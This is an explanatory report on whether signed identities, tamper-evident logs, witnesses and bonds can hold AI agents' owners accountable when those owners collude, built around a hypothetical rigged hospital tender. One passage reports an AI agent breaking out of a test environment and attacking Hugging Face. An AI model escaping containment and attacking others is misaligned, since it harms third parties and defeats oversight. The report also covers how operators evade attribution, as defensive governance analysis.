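# Cryptographic traceability of AI agents when the organizations behind them collude

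## AI agents, their principals and the records they leave

Cryptographic traceability is a way to govern AI agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf, for example by bidding, paying or writing to other systems. Each agent carries a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and its actions go into a log that nobody can alter without detection. Anyone with access to the log can then link an action to the agent that took it and to that agent's owner. Researchers and regulators in several countries now recommend similar schemes, mostly to deal with ordinary mishaps, such as finding out whose agent paid the wrong account. But owners may secretly agree to misuse their agents together, and the scheme then has to work against the people who run it. Its success in that case depends on what the log proves, whether the risk of discovery deters the owners, and who besides the culprits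 can notice or stop the harm.

### The parties behind an agent

Most agents in use today run on a large language model, a program that is trained on text, takes instructions and returns text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an agent differs from a model by working in a loop. The agent plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into real actions, such as a payment order or a change to a database, and feeds the results back. The harness can also make the agent wait for a person's approval.

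Several organisations may be behind one agent. The model provider trained the language model and usually runs it for paying customers. The deployer operates the agent but need not have built any of it. For example, Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into its own products (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, *Visibility into AI Agents*, 2024). The principal is the organisation or person the agent acts for. A company that deploys an agent for its own business is also its principal. This is usual for business agents, so "principal" here nearly always means the company that deploys the agent.

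The deployer generally has access to everything the agent outputs, as Chan and colleagues point out, while the operator of a tool or website that the agent uses sees only what reaches its own service. So the principal has the fullest view of what an agent did and what instructions it had.

### One action, from instruction to log entry

Company A, a hypothetical supplier of infusion pumps, bids for hospital contracts through an agent. Tracing one of these bids into a log requires a little standard cryptography.

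A hash is a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a second file with the same hash. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer's private key produces the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it belongs to that exact message. An agent identity is an identifier that an agent can prove is its own with such a signature. It is usually backed by a certificate signed by an organisation that vouches for the agent.

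An append-only log accepts new entries at the end and offers no way to change or remove old ones. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. The hash of entry *n* is *h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁), where *e*ₙ is the content of the entry and H is the hash function. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. A hash-chained log is therefore tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect an edit even though the chain does not prevent it.

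Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, put these pieces together in a design that they published with open-source code. Fitted to A's bid, it works like this:

1. A sales manager at A tells the agent to bid for the hospital's pump contract and sets a lower limit for the price.
2. The model works out a bid. The agent's software signs the request with the agent's private key and attaches the certificate that A issued.
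3. At the hospital, a checkpoint that runs outside any language model tests the signature against the agent's identifier, which in ATI is the hash of its public key. It also confirms that A issued the certificate, that the certificate is still in date and that the hospital has not struck A off its list of partners.
4. The checkpoint compares the hospital's own agent, which is about to handle the bid, with the version the hospital approved: same model, same tools, same standing instructions.
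5. Each time that agent tries to read or write a record, the checkpoint applies the hospital's rules on what a request from outside may do. (In Nguyen and Husain's trial, outsiders could read records but never change them. A tender system would need a rule that lets them submit a bid.)
6. The allowed action goes into the hospital's log. The entry holds the identifier of the requesting agent, the model that acted, the time, the tool, a hash of the data that went into the tool, and the hash of the previous entry. The hospital's key signs it.

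That entry holds a hash of the bid, not the bid itself. This keeps the price confidential, but an investigator has to get the document from A or from the hospital and check it against the hash. The entry also leaves out the manager's instruction in step 1. Nguyen and Husain write that hashes of the prompt, and a record of who delegated what to whom, would fit in the same entry, but their system does not capture them yet.

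### What the proposals promise

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) proposes markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an unforgeable identifier in a central directory. It could enter the market only after someone had verified its owner's legal identity and bound the identifier to it. An append-only, hash-chained ledger would record transactions and decisions in enough detail for an overseer to trace a harmful outcome back through many agents to the decision that caused it. The paper describes the result as "an unbroken chain of accountability" that ends with a real person or company.

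*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an overseer using the ledger would need to establish to reach a defensible verdict: what the agent did, in what context, whether that broke a stated rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A single missing field can prevent a verdict. If the log has no field for approvals, for example, its entries can't show whether A's manager approved the bid. The paper rates trustworthiness on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, and signed. A third party can check a signed record without relying on the system that produced it. Only two of the approaches surveyed in the paper made tampering evident or protected their records cryptographically. Delay is a weak reason to omit these protections, since the paper's prototype added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to an action, and the checks in ATI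 take about 174 microseconds per request.

European law requires less than the researchers do. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, so that their functioning can be traced to a degree that suits their purpose. This wording does not require a hash chain or a signature. The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI that counts as high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant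 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses. Bidding for supply contracts is not among these examples, so Article 12 would probably not require a log from A's agent even in 2028.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Auditability means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. The report makes developers responsible for building logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and traces of the model's reasoning,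 including plans it rejected. Deployers are responsible for configuring the logging, including making the log tamper-evident and protecting it.

Traceability concerns what people can find out later. Nguyen and Husain write that four of ATI's five layers can refuse a request, while the accountability layer, which keeps the log, "blocks nothing". In their experiments, the four blocking layers raised the share of failed attempts from 43% to 84% across 14 kinds of simulated attack. In one of the 14, called collusion, a single request gathers private data from two offices of the same organisation and combines them. That attack failed 31% of the time with no defences and 32% with all four blocking layers, a difference within the noise. The log flagged it for review, but Nguyen and Husain chose not to block it because an honest task that needs data from two offices looks exactly the same.

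### When the principals are the wrongdoers

Three different things can go wrong with agents that are fully traceable, and the proposals do not always keep them apart.

Traceability works well when one principal misuses its own agent. Suppose A has its agent attach a forged safety certificate to the bid. Everyone else in the market then has interests opposed to A's. The hospital has the signed request in its own log, A's competitors have good reason to complain, and the agent's identity can be traced to A.

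Agents may also coordinate without being told to. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without exchanging messages. The principals gain from the higher prices, so they probably won't look hard for the cause. But they have hidden nothing, and their logs are as reliable as any other principal's.

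Alternatively, the principals may collude by agreeing on the misuse among themselves and instructing their agents accordingly. A group of principals who secretly coordinate in this way is called a ring, and the rest of this report covers only rings.

A ring differs because the wrongdoers themselves hold the keys, keep the logs and hire the auditors. Current designs give them these jobs by default. The Singapore report makes the deployer responsible for protecting the log. In ATI, each organisation issues its own agents' certificates, approves their standing instructions, writes its own rules and keeps its own log. The check on standing instructions can detect that an outsider has replaced them with harmful ones, but not that the principal approved harmful instructions in the first place, because the instructions in use then match the approved version. Whoever holds the key to a log can also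 rewrite it, as Nguyen and Husain concede.

The scenarios in this literature tend to centre on an honest organisation. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's risk and compliance staff open a review to find out which version of the model was running, with which settings, and who had approved it. Better records help these staff because they want the answer, but a bank that was colluding with others would want the review to find nothing. Reid and colleagues survey a wide range of things that can go wrong between organisations' agents, but expressly leave out cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules.

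In addition to the ledger, Tomašev and colleagues want automated searches for collusion, deposits that a misbehaving agent forfeits, and independent human overseers. They argue that many imperfect layers add up to a robust defence as long as they fail for largely unrelated reasons. Collusion among the principals can break that condition, because a single decision can corrupt the instructions, the log and the choice of auditor together. Only the layers controlled by an outside party keep their value, meaning anyone with a role in the scheme who does not belong to the colluding group or profit from it.

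### A rigged tender, and worse

In a hypothetical tender, company A and its competitors B and C all bid through AI agents to sell infusion pumps to the same hospital. Company D runs the shared log that records the bids. With honest competition, the contract would go for about €1 million. Before the tender, the sales directors of the three suppliers agree that A will win this year, B next year and C the year after. A instructs its agent to bid €1.2 million, and B and C instruct theirs to stay above €1.25 million. All three bids have valid signatures and current certificates, and D's log records them correctly, but the hospital pays about €200,000 too much. Rivals who take turns at winning are an old problem in public purchasing.

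The hospital is an outside party, and so is D as long as it takes no share of the gains. But D is less independent of the three suppliers than the hospital is if they pay for the log.

A ring could do worse than overcharge a hospital. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could greatly increase the impact of "coordinated groups who wish to cause harm", since an agent can supply expertise and labour that the group lacks. Several firms could set their agents to defraud the public, for instance by trading a worthless security back and forth until small investors mistake the activity for real demand. Manufacturers who share a faulty pump component could have their agents file clean test reports and answer complaints one at a time, so that no regulator sees the pattern. Officials and companies could together use agents to seize political power, with the agents doing surveillance and administration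 that would otherwise require thousands of willing people.

After reading D's log, a court can order the suppliers to repay the hospital, but it cannot bring back patients who died while the test reports showed no problems. A group that has taken over a state may also control the court.

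## What a signed record proves when the signers collude

Suppose the hospital suspects the three pump suppliers of colluding and asks an expert to examine D's log. All the signatures are valid and all the hashes match. The expert can confirm whose keys signed the bids, in what order D entered them, and that nobody has altered the entries since. But the expert can't tell whether the documents behind the entries are true, whether the log contains everything the agents did, or whether the suppliers set their prices independently.

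### What follows from a valid log

A valid signature on A's bid shows only that someone with access to A's private key signed it, which could be the agent, an employee or a thief. The hash chain fixes the order of the entries, but their times come from D's clock. The chain also protects old entries only if someone other than D has kept a copy of a later hash. Otherwise D could replace entry 40, recalculate every hash after it and sign the result. For this reason, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) has auditors check a log against a checkpoint, which is a signed copy of the log's latest hash held by another party.

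The cryptography does not test whether an entry is true. If A's agent files a test report with invented measurements, the log preserves them unchanged. In *PeerReview*, a paper on detecting misbehaving computers in a network, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its messages may follow every rule of the network, so only outside information, such as a satellite image or a reading from another station nearby, would expose the error. For the pumps, the equivalent is a test by a laboratory that the manufacturers do not control.

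The completeness of a signed record needs a separate test. Auditors of company accounts have long distinguished between whether the recorded events happened and whether the books contain every event. Signatures and hash chains help answer only the first question, because no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal and guarantees only the integrity of the events that reach it.

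Zhao proves, within a formal model, that no audit can support a claim of complete logging without an independent record that every relevant action must reach. In Zhao's worked example, a firm's agent sends emails through a gateway that keeps its own delivery log, and an auditor matches the two logs in both directions. The hospital can likewise match the bids it received against the bids in D's log, and any bid that appears in only one of them needs explaining. But messages between the suppliers never reach the hospital's systems, so the hospital has nothing to match them against.

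Numbering the entries helps a little. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents involving many agents, places recorders at five points that an agent must pass to act: calling the model, using a tool, writing to another agent, writing to memory and delegating a task. Each channel has its own number sequence, so a missing entry leaves a gap. This works only for channels that have a recorder. The three sales directors made their agreement without using an agent, so no sequence number is missing.

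The reason for an action is even harder to recover. In the email example, the firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's account, but the log of the server that issues permissions has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete for that period, this one email refutes the firm's claim. It still doesn't show what the user understood or intended when the confirmation appeared. According to Zhao, that can't be recovered even when every record is present.

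Zhao proposes settling the exact claim before anyone opens a log. An auditable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Such an audit can support the claim "Every bid the hospital received for this tender is in D's log, unaltered". No list of records would be enough to support "Our agents bid independently", although a single leaked message could contradict it.

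### Merkle trees and witnesses

Checking an entry in a long hash chain is tedious because a reader has to recalculate every link from that entry to the latest hash. Large logs use a Merkle tree instead. The log's software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. In a log of eight entries, the proof that entry 3 belongs to the tree consists of the three hashes for entry 4, entries 1–2, and entries 5–8. The reader combines them with the hash of entry 3 and checks that the result equals the root. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites a proof of 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

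A similar proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the operator got from an older root to a newer one only by adding entries. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates that browsers now enforce, uses both kinds of proof.

Neither proof helps a reader who sees only one version of the log. D could create a split view by keeping two trees, showing one to the hospital and the other to a regulator, and giving each valid proofs. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the designers of Certificate Transparency saw this danger and wanted readers to compare roots, but left the method to future work. Syta and colleagues later proposed a method in which a group of independent witnesses countersigns each root before any reader accepts it. *NovaFabric* adopts this method for records of AI agents' work.

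If there are ten witnesses and readers accept a root only with seven countersignatures, D needs at least four corrupt witnesses to maintain a split view. Two conflicting roots need 14 signatures between them, so at least four witnesses must sign both. An honest witness wouldn't do this, because it signs a new root only if that root extends the last one it signed.

### When the log's operator joins the ring

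Suppose D now takes a share of the suppliers' gains. If nobody else holds a checkpoint, D can rewrite the whole history of the tender. Enough honest witnesses can prevent this, but D still decides what goes into the record. Witnesses only compare roots, so they can't detect that D left out a nurse's complaint or that an entry refers to a forged test report.

A receipt closes part of this gap. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for the internet's main standards body, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) have the log issue a signed receipt for each record it accepts. A hospital with a receipt can prove that the record existed, whatever D says later. They combine receipts with attestation, which is evidence about the software and configuration that produced a record. For important actions, they would register records with several logs and compare the logs.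 They acknowledge that their design does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude across all the roles.

A refusal to respond is hard to prove because it looks like a breakdown. If the hospital sends D a complaint and gets no receipt, D can blame the network. *Babylon* (2022) proves a strict version of this problem for blockchains whose participants put down deposits. When such a system stalls, nobody can prove beyond dispute which participant broke the rules, even on a reliable network, without further assumptions about whom to trust. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) assumes limits on network delays and on the number of colluders, and uses statements from many witnesses that an expected message never came as evidence. In *Vigil* (2026), an accusation becomes proof that others can check once more than half of the participants make it. So a designer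 can treat D's silence as proof only where most of the parties watching D are honest, and elsewhere only as a reason to investigate.

Another common safeguard is to have both sides sign each transaction, but this too depends on one of them being honest. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a ledger of this kind for agents. A can't later deny a bid that both its agent and the hospital's agent signed, but a record signed by A's and B's agents contains whatever A and B wanted it to contain. Zhou's security results don't cover this case, because they assume an attacker who can take over agents but not the people, companies and certificate issuers behind them, whereas in a ring those are the attackers.

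### What an honest observer can catch

*PeerReview* gives a more exact idea of how much honesty a system of logs needs. Each node (a computer in the network) keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. With each message it sends a signed hash of its log, which commits it to everything logged up to that point. Other nodes, acting as its witnesses, collect these signed hashes, demand the log and check that it has only one version. They then run the recorded inputs through a clean copy of the node's software. If the output differs from the log, the witnesses have proof of misbehaviour that anyone can verify.

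Haeberlen and colleagues prove that honest nodes never expose an honest node. They also prove that if a node breaks the rules in a way that observably affects an honest node, directly or through a chain of messages, the honest nodes will eventually expose at least one of the guilty nodes involved or suspect it permanently. This second guarantee covers only such faults, and it requires each node to be honest or to have at least one honest witness.

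Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the last condition with a node B that lends out storage space. Node C borrows some and then, against the rules, asks for more without returning it. B can detect the violation, but node A receives only a correct-looking reply from B, so A can't expose C if B doesn't report it. They consider such cases unimportant in practice because the faulty nodes appear to the honest ones to be behaving correctly. That is reasonable for a storage network but not for a tender, because the hospital still overpays by €200,000 even though every message it receives from the ring could have come from an honest supplier with high costs.

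Part of the difficulty is that a protocol's rules may not prohibit the misconduct. Haeberlen and colleagues imagine a storage system in which each user declares how much space to contribute and may declare zero. Fault detection can't catch freeloaders in this system because they break none of the protocol's rules. Similarly, a bid of €1.25 million is valid under the protocol. The suppliers violated competition law, but the software that replays their logs doesn't test for that.

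More witnesses help if the ring doesn't choose them. Suppose a network has *N* nodes, a share *φ* of them is corrupt, and the witnesses are a random draw. To keep the chance that any node ends up with only corrupt witnesses below *P*, each node needs

*ψ* = ln(1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*N*)) / ln *φ*

witnesses, rounded up. With 1,000 nodes and *P* at 0.1%, that is 12 witnesses per node if 30% are corrupt and 20 if half are. The number grows slowly, so a random draw from a large pool is a cheap defence even against a big ring. But if A, B and C witness one another's logs, no number is enough. Paying for independent auditors raises problems of its own, which a later section takes up.

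Replaying an agent's work is also less conclusive than replaying ordinary software. *PeerReview* assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, but a language model's outputs often vary, so a mismatch may come from tampering or from normal variation. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that the reproducibility of their outputs differed by a factor of 5.8. Even an exact match proves only that A's agent followed A's instructions.

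### Proving guilt from contradictory signatures

The hospital might have ten organisations keep the log jointly instead of relying on D. A Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol lets *n* participants agree on a single record even if up to *t* of them lie or fail. The usual design needs *n* = 3*t* + 1 participants, so ten participants can tolerate three.

If more than *t* participants collude, they may be able to break the agreement, so that two honest participants accept contradictory records. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines how many of the colluders can be identified afterwards. It defines a protocol as having (*m*, *k*, *d*) forensic support if, whenever more than *t* but at most *m* participants collude and agreement breaks, the messages received by *k* honest participants are enough to prove the guilt of at least *d* colluders. The proof must convince any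 outsider, without an assumption about how many participants are honest. The best possible values are (2*t*, 1, *t* + 1).

For *n* = 10 and *t* = 3, this comes to (6, 1, 4). Up to three colluders can't break the agreement. Four, five or six can, but the messages one honest participant has kept are then enough to convict at least four of them. With seven or more, there is no guarantee of convicting anyone.

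The number four comes from the same arithmetic as for the witnesses. Participants accept a record only with 2*t* + 1 = 7 signatures. Two contradictory records from the same round of voting carry 14 signatures from ten participants, so at least four signed both, which an honest participant never does. If the contradiction spans several rounds, investigators also need the statements participants made to justify changing their votes. Seven colluders can produce a complete set of signatures without any honest participant, so the decisive statements may never reach anyone outside their group.

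Small design choices can destroy this evidence. Sheng and colleagues compare two versions of PBFT, a classic protocol, that are equally safe with up to *t* faults. In one, every message carries a digital signature, and the protocol reaches the best possible values. The other replaces some signatures with authentication codes, which are faster but rely on a secret shared by sender and receiver. Since the receiver could have forged such a code, it proves nothing to a third party, and investigators may be unable to convict anyone. Some other protocols need only 2*t* + 1 participants if the network is reliable. With any of these, investigators can be sure of proving at most one participant guilty, even with the complete records of every honest one. Anyone buying a shared log for agents should therefore ask what evidence it leaves after a failure, as well as how many faults it survives.

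These checks catch signers who contradict themselves, but not a false story that all the signers repeat. The pump suppliers don't need to show different logs to different readers. Their bids are real, the ten organisations record them correctly, and agreement never breaks, so the forensic procedure never starts. Likewise, if the manufacturers of the faulty component all sign the same clean test report, there is no conflicting record to compare it with.

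### Taking away a bond

Several proposals would have agents put money at risk. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent deposit a bond, or stake, before it accepts tasks with serious consequences. A program on a blockchain would hold the money and confiscate it if someone identified unsafe or malicious behaviour. The sample code in *AgentCity* (2026) locks a stake for each agent and task, and splits any confiscated money equally between a treasury and an insurance pool. Checkers can put up stakes too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a public registry of agents where one way to validate an agent's work is to have a checker with its own stake rerun the task.

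The theory behind such schemes comes from blockchains that give voting power in proportion to deposits. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, ask when such a system can make an attacker lose money without harming honest participants. By an attack they mean causing honest participants to accept contradictory histories. They prove three theorems:

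| Conditions | Attacker's share of the stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive on time, but honest participants may be offline | One half or more | No system can punish the attacker and spare the honest |
| Honest participants are always online, but message delays have no known limit | One third or more | No system can guarantee that the attacker loses anything |
| Honest participants are always online, and message delays have a known limit | Less than two thirds | A system exists that punishes the attacker and spares the honest |

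Below the shares in the first two rows, a good protocol prevents the attack outright, so there is nothing to punish.

In the proof of the first theorem, two groups, X and Y, have equal stakes. X is dishonest and stops talking to Y. The system has to keep working when participants go offline, so Y continues to confirm transactions alone. X privately confirms transactions that conflict with Y's, then later publishes everything at once, as if its messages had only been delayed. Someone who arrives then sees two histories, each of which looks like the work of honest participants who heard nothing from the other side. If Y were dishonest and X honest, this newcomer would see exactly the same messages. A system that confiscates X's stake in the first case would therefore also confiscate it in the second, where X is honest, so no rule can punish the dishonest group and spare the honest one in both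 cases.

The second theorem depends on how long messages can take to arrive. If there is no limit, two honest groups may not discover for months that they hold contradictory histories, and by then the attacker has withdrawn its stake. The protocol behind the third theorem avoids this by keeping stakes locked for longer than the worst possible delay, which Budish and colleagues put at perhaps a day or a week. An attack then produces a certificate of guilt, a set of signed messages that proves some of the attackers guilty, and honest participants receive it before the stakes can be withdrawn. Even so, an attacker can limit its loss to one third of the total stake in the system, so one that owns 60% of the total can keep about 44% of its own money.

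The first thing to get right about a bond on agents is how long to hold it. A day or a week may be enough to expose contradictory messages, but the hospital may need years to notice that A, B and C take turns winning. If A gets its bond back when it delivers the pumps, it will have the money long before anyone looks for a pattern.

Who controls the bond matters as much. If the three suppliers and D run the escrow among themselves, the ring has all the votes, far above every bound in the table. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) argues that a penalty the bonded parties enforce on themselves does not bind a large enough coalition of them, so enforcement has to come from outside, for example from a court.

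An outside enforcer also has to decide when to seize a bond. The theorems concern offences that a computer can recognise from two conflicting signatures. A rigged bid produces no such conflict, so a bank that holds A's bond would need a judgment that the suppliers colluded, which the log alone can't provide. A bond makes it easier to collect a fine from a company that has since moved its assets, but the hospital must still prove its case.

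### From the agent to an account, and from the account to a person

Unlike the agents discussed so far, an agent outside the scheme has no certificate that leads to its principal. The evidence about it is split between the service it attacks or deceives, which sees its actions, and the vendor, the company that hosts the language model, which sees the calls to the model and knows which account made them. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack while OpenAI was separately investigating odd behaviour in one of its tests. The source became clear only when the findings of the two investigations were combined.

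*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this incident and proposes a way to join the two halves of the evidence. Authorised investigators, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, put distinctive content where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a reply to a scam message. They note the time and ask the vendor to search its logs for that content within a narrow window. The vendor returns a ranked list of matching sessions and the accounts behind them.

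A code works well if the operator isn't trying to hide, but software that rewords incoming text can remove it. Chocron and colleagues also tested signals that survive rewording, such as the caller's mood or the layout of a web page, and looked for combinations of five signals. The vendor's search found 96% to 97% of the marked sessions. It also matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations, 3.6% of unmarked sessions in which an agent worked on hacking exercises, and 10.6% of unmarked web pages. If 1,000 unrelated conversations were active in the window, about 15 would be on the list by chance. The list is a starting point for an investigation, but if the vendor suspended every account on it, most of the customers affected would be innocent.

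Determined operators lowered the success rate. When the operator's software knew all the candidate signals and rewrote them, the search found 19% of the marked conversations, compared with 94% of the web pages, where each signal appears in many places. Chocron and colleagues also exclude two cases that matter for rings: dishonest vendors, and agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, where no vendor has a log to search.

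If the search leads to A's account, the vendor's log may contain the text of the instructions to the agent, which the hospital's log lacks. A can't edit the vendor's log. This makes the vendor a valuable outside party, but only while it keeps its logs, which may be for much less than the three years the suppliers need to take their turns.

Investigators who trace an order to an account still have to find out who gave it. Several employees may share the account, a contractor may have set it up, or someone may have stolen the password. It may belong to a subsidiary with no staff of its own. Identifying the person takes ordinary evidence, such as login records, access badges, emails and testimony. Even then, the person who typed the instruction may not have known its purpose. In the pump tender, B's sales manager told the agent to stay above €1.25 million because the sales director had asked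 for it. The manager could honestly have believed this was a decision about margins. The director knew the real purpose, but had made the arrangement with A and C in person and never used the account.

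## Calculating whether the prospect of being traced deters

Before they agree on anything, the sales directors of A, B and C can work out what the log would prove. If they expect punishment to cost them more than collusion would earn, they may decide not to rig the tender. Deterrence means preventing an act through the prospect of punishment, and it can work even where nothing blocks the act.

### Gain, chance and penalty

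The usual calculation goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that people offend when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Doleac (2017), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, writes that cost as a function of the probability of conviction, the severity of the punishment and the offender's impatience. Leaving impatience aside for a moment, a year of collusion pays if

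*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is the year's gain, *p* the chance of punishment in that year and *F* the penalty.

The chance *p* is itself a product. Someone with the power to investigate must first suspect the ring. The investigation must then prove who did what, and finally a court or authority must make the culprits pay. So

*p* = suspicion × proof × sanction

where each factor is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have.

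Traceability mainly raises the chance of proving collusion once someone investigates. A signed log can settle who sent which bid and when, but someone needs a reason to check it. According to *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), a study of a bid-rigging cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino, many investigations start with a whistleblower or with a member who confesses in return for leniency. The Ticino cartel made its bids look competitive. Buyers' price benchmarks can also quickly come to reflect cartel prices, according to the study. If the suppliers also rigged last year's tender, A's bid of €1.2 million will look normal when the hospital compares it with last year's price.

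Suppose, for illustration, that the ring rigs 50 tenders like the hospital's each year and gains €200,000 from each, or €10 million in total. The penalty is €50 million. With ordinary records, the chance of suspicion is 20%, of proof 60% and of sanction 80%.

| Situation | Suspicion | Proof | Sanction | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | 20% | 60% | 80% | 9.6% | €4.8 million |
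| Perfect records | 20% | 100% | 80% | 16% | €8 million |
| Ordinary records, suspicion doubled | 40% | 60% | 80% | 19.2% | €9.6 million |
| Perfect records, suspicion doubled | 40% | 100% | 80% | 32% | €16 million |
| Perfect records, suspicion halved | 10% | 100% | 80% | 8% | €4 million |

Perfect records raise the expected penalty by two thirds, but colluding remains profitable. With these numbers, it becomes unprofitable only when better records are combined with a higher chance of suspicion. The chance of proof can rise only from 60% to 100%, whereas the chance of suspicion could in principle rise fivefold. Even perfect records would probably leave the chance of proof below 100%, because the log can't show that the three directors met.

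Agents might reduce suspicion. Harrington and Wei (2017) note in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* that a cartel with more firms involves more people, any of whom may give it away on purpose or by accident. If agents prepare the bids instead of employees, fewer people know about the cartel. In the example, halving suspicion more than cancels the benefit of perfect records.

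The other way to deter the ring is a larger penalty. It has to exceed *G*/*p*, which is €104 million with ordinary records and €62.5 million with perfect ones, so better records allow a smaller fine to deter the same ring. If a court only makes the suppliers repay their gain, they still profit on average unless they are caught every time.

A penalty deters less the later it arrives. If the suppliers discount future money at 10% a year, a penalty that arrives after five years counts only 62% as much as an immediate one. The €16 million in the best case then shrinks to €9.9 million, just below the gain.

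The suppliers' estimate of *p* matters more than its true value, which they don't know. They can only base their estimate on cases that become public. If investigators never open a log, the people whose actions it records will soon stop worrying about it, however good its cryptography.

### When no penalty is large enough

A company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the three suppliers bid through subsidiaries that have €8 million between them. Even if punishment were certain, it would cost them less than one year's gain, and a fine of €500 million would deter them no more than one of €50 million. Requiring a bond helps, but only up to the amount deposited. Directors of a company without assets can still be sent to prison, but only if investigators can connect the company to them, and the log is of little use for that.

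A ring may also expect to control the enforcer. Officials and companies who use agents to seize power will face an independent court only if they fail, and a successful takeover would also give them control of the records. If they expect a 70% chance of success, the chance of sanction falls from 80% to 24%. Even with perfect records and twice the chance of suspicion, the chance of punishment returns to 9.6%, while the prize is worth far more than €10 million a year.

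Irreversible harm poses a different problem, because the formula compares the penalty with the ring's gain and ignores the victims' loss. Manufacturers who hide a faulty component might save a few million euros, and a fine could well exceed that. But deterrence never works on everyone. Deterring nine rings out of ten would be a good result against price-fixing, because the authority could make the tenth pay the money back, but it would be disastrous against rings that sell lethal pumps, because the deaths can't be undone.

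### How often authorities catch cartels

The percentages in the table are invented. Research on cartels (groups of competitors that fix prices or divide up a market) gives some idea of realistic values, though it mostly estimates *p* as a whole, without separating suspicion, proof and sanction.

The most common method needs only the dates on which discovered cartels began and ended. It assumes that every active cartel has the same chance of ending in any given year, however old it is. The average duration is 1/λ, where λ is the yearly rate at which cartels end, so short-lived cartels imply a high rate. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, applied this method to 70 Spanish cartels that had lasted 9.4 years on average, and estimated a rate of 10.7% a year. Galano and García Oré (2026), in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, applied it to 44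 cartels punished in Peru that had lasted 3.5 years on average, and estimated 25% a year, with a range from 18% to 31%.

Both papers compare their results with earlier work, as do Harrington and Wei:

| Place | Cases | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 184 convictions, 1961–1988 | 13–17% |
| European Union | 86 convictions, 1969–2007 | About 13% |
| More than 20 developing countries | More than 200 cartels, 1995–2013 | 24% |
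| Spain | 70 cartels, decided 2011–2018 | 10.7% |
| Peru | 44 cartels, 1992–2024 | 18–31% |

A different method gives similar numbers for the European Union. Biologists estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The economist Peter Ormosi applied this method to firms, counting those that the European Commission caught more than once as recaptures. He estimated that the yearly chance of detection was mostly between 10% and 20% from 1985 to 2009.

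At 15% a year, 44% of cartels survive five years (0.85⁵ = 0.44), and about 61% survive the three years that A, B and C need to win once each. At the Spanish rate, 57% survive five years, and at the Peruvian midpoint, 24% do.

Estimates like these matter for setting fines. García-Verdugo and colleagues conclude that a deterrent fine in Spain must be at least nine times the cartel's yearly gain, or about €93 million for the pump ring. Peru's competition authority already sets fines by dividing a cartel's illegal profit by a probability of detection, but the probabilities it has used are high, averaging 54% in the 29 cases with data. Dividing by 54% instead of 25% cuts the fine by more than half. Galano and García Oré note that the authority adjusts the probability to how hard each cartel was to find, but they estimate only 26% for the easier cases and 14% for the harder ones. The designer of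 a bond or fine for agents could likewise set it too low by assuming that a complete log makes detection likely.

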